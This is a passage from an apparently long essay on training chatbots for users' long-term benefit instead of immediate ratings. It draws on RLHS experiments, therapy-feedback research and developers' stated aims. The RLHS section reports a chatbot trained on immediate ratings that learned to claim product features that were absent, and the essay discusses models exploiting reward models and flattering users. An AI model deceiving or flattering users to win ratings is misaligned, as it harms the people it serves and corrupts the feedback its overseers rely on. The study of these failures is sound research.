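people in each group. A difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per version, or 63,000 invitations if one in ten answers. Few academics could manage that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Its main difficulty would be that the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and that the difference may depend on the version they used.

Training needs more frequent signals, and Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The second uses a model to predict from a half-finished conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later outcomes.

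Predictions can fill the gaps between real outcomes without changing what training ultimately rewards. If Φ is the predicted outcome at each point, a method called potential-based shaping adds

Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)

to the reward for that reply. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate predictions cancel. Only the first and last remain. The first is the same whatever the model goes on to write, and developers set the last to zero. The best way to conduct the conversation is therefore still the one with the best real outcome. This works only if somebody measures real outcomes. A developer who drops the follow-ups and trains on the predictions alone has built another reward model, with errors that training can exploit.

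Delayed ratings can also mislead when people answer honestly. Many of the Cambridge-Somerville men were still grateful thirty years later for a programme with no measurable benefit. A model could earn similar gratitude by telling users how much progress they have made. A model that had persuaded the woman that her sister was a narcissist might get a top rating from her a month later, because she would still believe it and so wouldn't have noticed any harm to report.

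### Showing the consequences before asking

Liang and colleagues tried to get the advantages of a later rating without the wait. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows a rater a simulated consequence of the advice before asking for a rating. They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the conversation has led the user to expect:

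immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the user now believes

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given a separate prediction of events

A model can raise the first quantity by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the second this way if the program that predicts events ignores the model's description of them. The prediction may still be wrong, but misleading the user about it doesn't raise the second quantity.

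Their main test simulated a shop. The customer needed a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. After the customer bought a product or left, a larger language model rated the service, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers scored the actual result as −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price paid.

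Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real result below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both measures.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
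| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the honest chatbot from the misleading one until they learned what they had bought, which is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in benefit. Training on either kind of rating had little effect on flattery outside the shopping task. On a separate sycophancy test, a model sided with the user's stated opinion 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

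The method is harder to apply to a family quarrel. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but a simulator would have to predict how the user's sister will react to a message, based on a description the user wrote while angry with her. If the simulator treats that description as accurate, the simulated sister will behave as badly as the user expects, and cutting her off will look wise. The simulation would still reflect the user's bias, even though it is independent of the chatbot's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

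Judging an outcome by a user's parting words is less reliable than checking it. In an experiment from *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model helped simulated shoppers and learned from the attempts that an automatic judge rated successful. Two of five runs ended with scores of 55 and 57, close to the 62 of models that learned from the true results. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In those three, shoppers who had got nothing thanked the model warmly for its effort and left, and the judge mistook their politeness for success. People who bring their troubles to a chatbot are probably at least as polite, so a judge could make the same mistake with them.

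### Symptom scales and expert judgement

Depression and anxiety questionnaires measure the user's state rather than the conversation, so flattery affects them less directly. Scales of functioning also cover areas such as work and social life. These measures suit apps for people with a known problem. Most people who ask an ordinary assistant about a quarrel have no disorder, so their scores have little room to improve, and a sound decision may not change them. Regular questionnaires would also give a company intimate data about its users. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, with the user's consent, and point out that companies already train on engagement without auditing its effects.

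Even a good scale becomes less useful when the helper is trying to improve the score. A model judged on people's anxiety scores a week later could persuade them to describe their nerves as excitement. Therapy research has a milder version of this problem because patients in many trials discuss with their therapists the same questionnaire that researchers later use to measure success.

Experts can instead score specific behaviour, such as whether a reply states another person's motives as fact. This would catch some of the endorsement in replies that lay raters miss. Scores are available quickly, and other language models can learn to apply the experts' scoring guide at scale. But experts score only what a reply contains, and the presence of an empathic remark barely predicts how therapy will turn out.

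Experts are also poor at predicting outcomes. In one study, clinicians judged that 3 of their 550 patients were likely to get worse, but 40 did. Developers can reasonably trust a therapist to recognize an unfounded accusation, but shouldn't assume that replies therapists like will help people.

### Letting users choose a role

Anderson and colleagues would leave the standard assistant unchanged and have companies offer an optional mode for long-term well-being. Users of this mode would choose the model's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. A coach would briefly explain any disagreement, based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes at any time.

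The mode would also respond to patterns over time. If someone asked every night for reassurance about the same ambiguous text messages, the model might point this out and ask whether they wanted a different kind of help. Companies would publish what each mode aims to increase and run the same tests after every major update.

Letting people choose the kind of model they talk to is the best answer to the charge of paternalism, because a person who asks for a coach has agreed to hear things she may not like. Anderson and colleagues concede that it isn't a complete answer, since defaults and labels also steer people. It may also fail to reach the people who most need a coach, since a woman who is certain that her sister is to blame has little reason to select one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between agreeing, neutral and challenging models, more than half picked the one that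 agreed.

Developers still have to decide how to train the chosen mode. If they trained the coach on users' immediate ratings, it would learn to challenge people only in ways they enjoy. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point against companies that would change the product but not the training.

| Target | What developers collect | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | A tap after a reply | Almost none | Users reward agreement |
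| Delayed ratings | An answer days or weeks later | Long waits, few answers | Gratitude without benefit, unnoticed harm |
| Hindsight ratings | A judgement after a simulated consequence | Building a good simulator | The simulator misjudges people |
| Symptom and functioning scales | Repeated questionnaires | Users' time and privacy | Little room for healthy users to improve |
| Expert ratings | Scores for specific behaviour | Experts' time | Approved behaviour has no effect |
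| Chosen modes | The user's choice of role | Training and testing each mode | People who need a challenge avoid it |

### How therapists use session ratings

Therapists also use felt support as information about a patient during treatment. In feedback-informed treatment, patients regularly fill in short scales and the therapist adjusts the treatment in response. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry* (van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) describes a common version called PCOMS. Before each session, the patient marks four lines to show how she is doing, and afterwards she marks four more to rate the session. If she seems dissatisfied or reticent, the therapist asks why. Even when she scores the session above 36 out of 40, the therapist asks what would make it better.

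The benefits are real but small. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, reports that the largest meta-analysis, of 58 studies with 21,699 patients, found that feedback reduced symptoms by a *d* of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). This means the average patient whose therapist got feedback did better than about 56% of patients whose therapists did not. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout. For patients who were doing badly, the effect reached 0.35 to 0.49 in analyses where therapists also got tools for working out what was wrong.

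Estimates for PCOMS itself vary more: 0.40 across 8 studies, 0.27 across 18, and 0.13 across 13. These trials mostly tested the two scales together, so they can't show how much the session rating adds beyond the score for how the patient is doing.

Some replications failed. Van Oenen and colleagues tried PCOMS with patients in acute crisis in Amsterdam. After six weeks, patients who gave feedback had improved by 0.31 standard deviations on a separate symptom questionnaire, compared with 0.56 for those in ordinary care. After three months, the groups did not clearly differ (0.60 and 0.71), though by then fewer than half of the 287 patients in the analysis had scores. De Jong and colleagues mention other work suggesting that warnings about poor progress can demoralize therapists who don't know how to respond.

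Asking patients about their relationship with the therapist doesn't reliably improve it either. *The short-term effect on alliance and satisfaction of using patient feedback scales* reports a randomized trial of the feedback system PCOMS that found no effect on alliance or satisfaction after six weeks. *Systematic Client Feedback in Youth Mental Health and Addiction Care* also reports no gain in alliance among young patients. But de Jong and colleagues cite a trial in which alliance grew faster with feedback over the first two months, and patients whose alliance grew more also did better.

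Feedback probably helps mainly by correcting therapists' optimism. Therapists who expect 3 patients to get worse, when 40 will, need a warning about the others. But feedback can't help if therapists ignore it, as up to half of them did in some trials.

### Strain and repair

A poor session rating often reflects what therapists call a rupture, meaning a strain in their bond with the client or disagreement about goals or tasks. The client may confront the therapist or withdraw, for example by giving short answers and changing the subject. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (*r* = −0.21). They also cite two earlier meta-analyses in which repairing a rupture was associated with better outcomes (*r* = 0.24 and 0.29).

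These correlations don't show that repair causes recovery, since patients who are already doing well may find it easier to make up with a therapist. The more direct test is to train therapists in repair and see whether their patients benefit. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that a meta-analysis of such training found no significant effect on patients' outcomes, although an earlier meta-analysis had found one.

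Ruptures aren't always a bad sign. In one of Babl and colleagues' four studies, which followed 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures late in treatment were associated with worse symptoms but more improvement in relationships with other people. With so few patients this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that some of them had learned to disagree openly.

Therapists can repair a rupture without changing their opinion. They invite the patient to talk about it, take her experience of it seriously and accept their share of the blame. When the woman from the birthday lunch writes "So you think I am selfish?", a model could admit that its question sounded like an accusation and still decline to judge her sister. A model trained only on felt support would more likely learn to avoid ruptures or to end them by giving in.

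### A minimum instead of a maximum

Therapists who use session ratings in this way look mainly for low scores, which makes statistical sense. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* describes how patients' alliance ratings bunch near the top of the scale early in therapy. When most patients give nearly full marks, a therapist learns little from one more point but can easily spot a low score.

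A study of young people in mental health and addiction care suggests another reason not to aim for a high average rating. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances had no better results than other therapists. A client's own alliance did predict outcome when the analysis separated it from the therapist's average across clients. Other research suggests that better therapists do form better alliances, so the question isn't settled. But a chatbot is like a single therapist shared by all its users, so a developer who picks the version with the highest average rating is relying on the kind of average that didn't predict outcome in the youth study.

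A training scheme could reflect this by penalizing low felt support without rewarding high felt support. If F is felt support, F_min the minimum and Q some other measure of quality, such as expert ratings or later outcomes, the reward could be

reward = Q − λ · max(0, F_min − F)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that both scores run from 0 to 10, the minimum is 7 and λ is 2. These numbers are invented.

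| Reply | Q | F | Q + F | Reward with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but cold | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Comforting, doesn't take sides | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Comforting and takes her side | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Training on Q alone favours the cold reply, and adding the two scores favours the one that takes her side. Setting a minimum for felt support favours the comforting reply that doesn't take sides. The earlier worked example went wrong because agreement kept raising felt support while reducing benefit. With a minimum, felt support above that level adds nothing to the model's reward.

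The scheme has weaknesses. Below the minimum, agreeing with users may still be the easiest way to raise the rating. Above it, the result depends entirely on Q, so developers still need one of the imperfect measures in the earlier table. The right minimum is also unknown. If ratings bunch near the top, it may have to be high to be useful. The minimum would have to apply to each conversation, since a good average can hide the users who felt dismissed. None of the training experiments described so far used such a minimum.

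Developers could borrow the therapists' practice more directly by teaching a model to ask users whether it has misunderstood them and to change its approach if they say it has. Their answers would guide the conversation but would not be part of the reward. The same separation matters in clinics, where De Jong and colleagues report that therapists worry about managers using the scores to judge their performance. That would give therapists a reason to seek good scores instead of honest ones.

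### What developers say they aim for

The largest developers no longer describe users' approval as their goal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, distinguishes being helpful from pleasing the user. Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing, avoid flattery and encourage only the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and show that it cares about the person having other sources too. Anthropic also rejects paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

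The account of benefit in Anthropic's constitution is close to a theory based on informed desires, combined with a few items from an objective list, such as honesty and real connection with others. One passage is closer to felt support. It says Anthropic wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which a model can also achieve by agreeing with them. Anthropic compares the right kind of engagement to a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion. The distinction is sensible, but a thumbs-up can't capture it. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that Claude may not always live up to it.

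According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI says that after an update made GPT-4o more flattering, it changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also worked with more than 90 physicians on guides for grading difficult conversations, and added reminders to take breaks. If a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help her think it through rather than decide for her.

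OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are an ambiguous sign for emotional support, because nearly a quarter of the people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment came to want the model more while liking it less, and counting return visits could classify them as successes. The company's final test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a decent question for a designer to ask, but it again depends on a feeling, in this case the staff member's rather than the user's.

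Published measurements are much scarcer than aims. In a study that is among the most detailed, Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust Claude with more. The data also end before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it helped. OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab tracked people's loneliness and dependence, but it compared ways of talking to ChatGPT, not models trained toward different targets.
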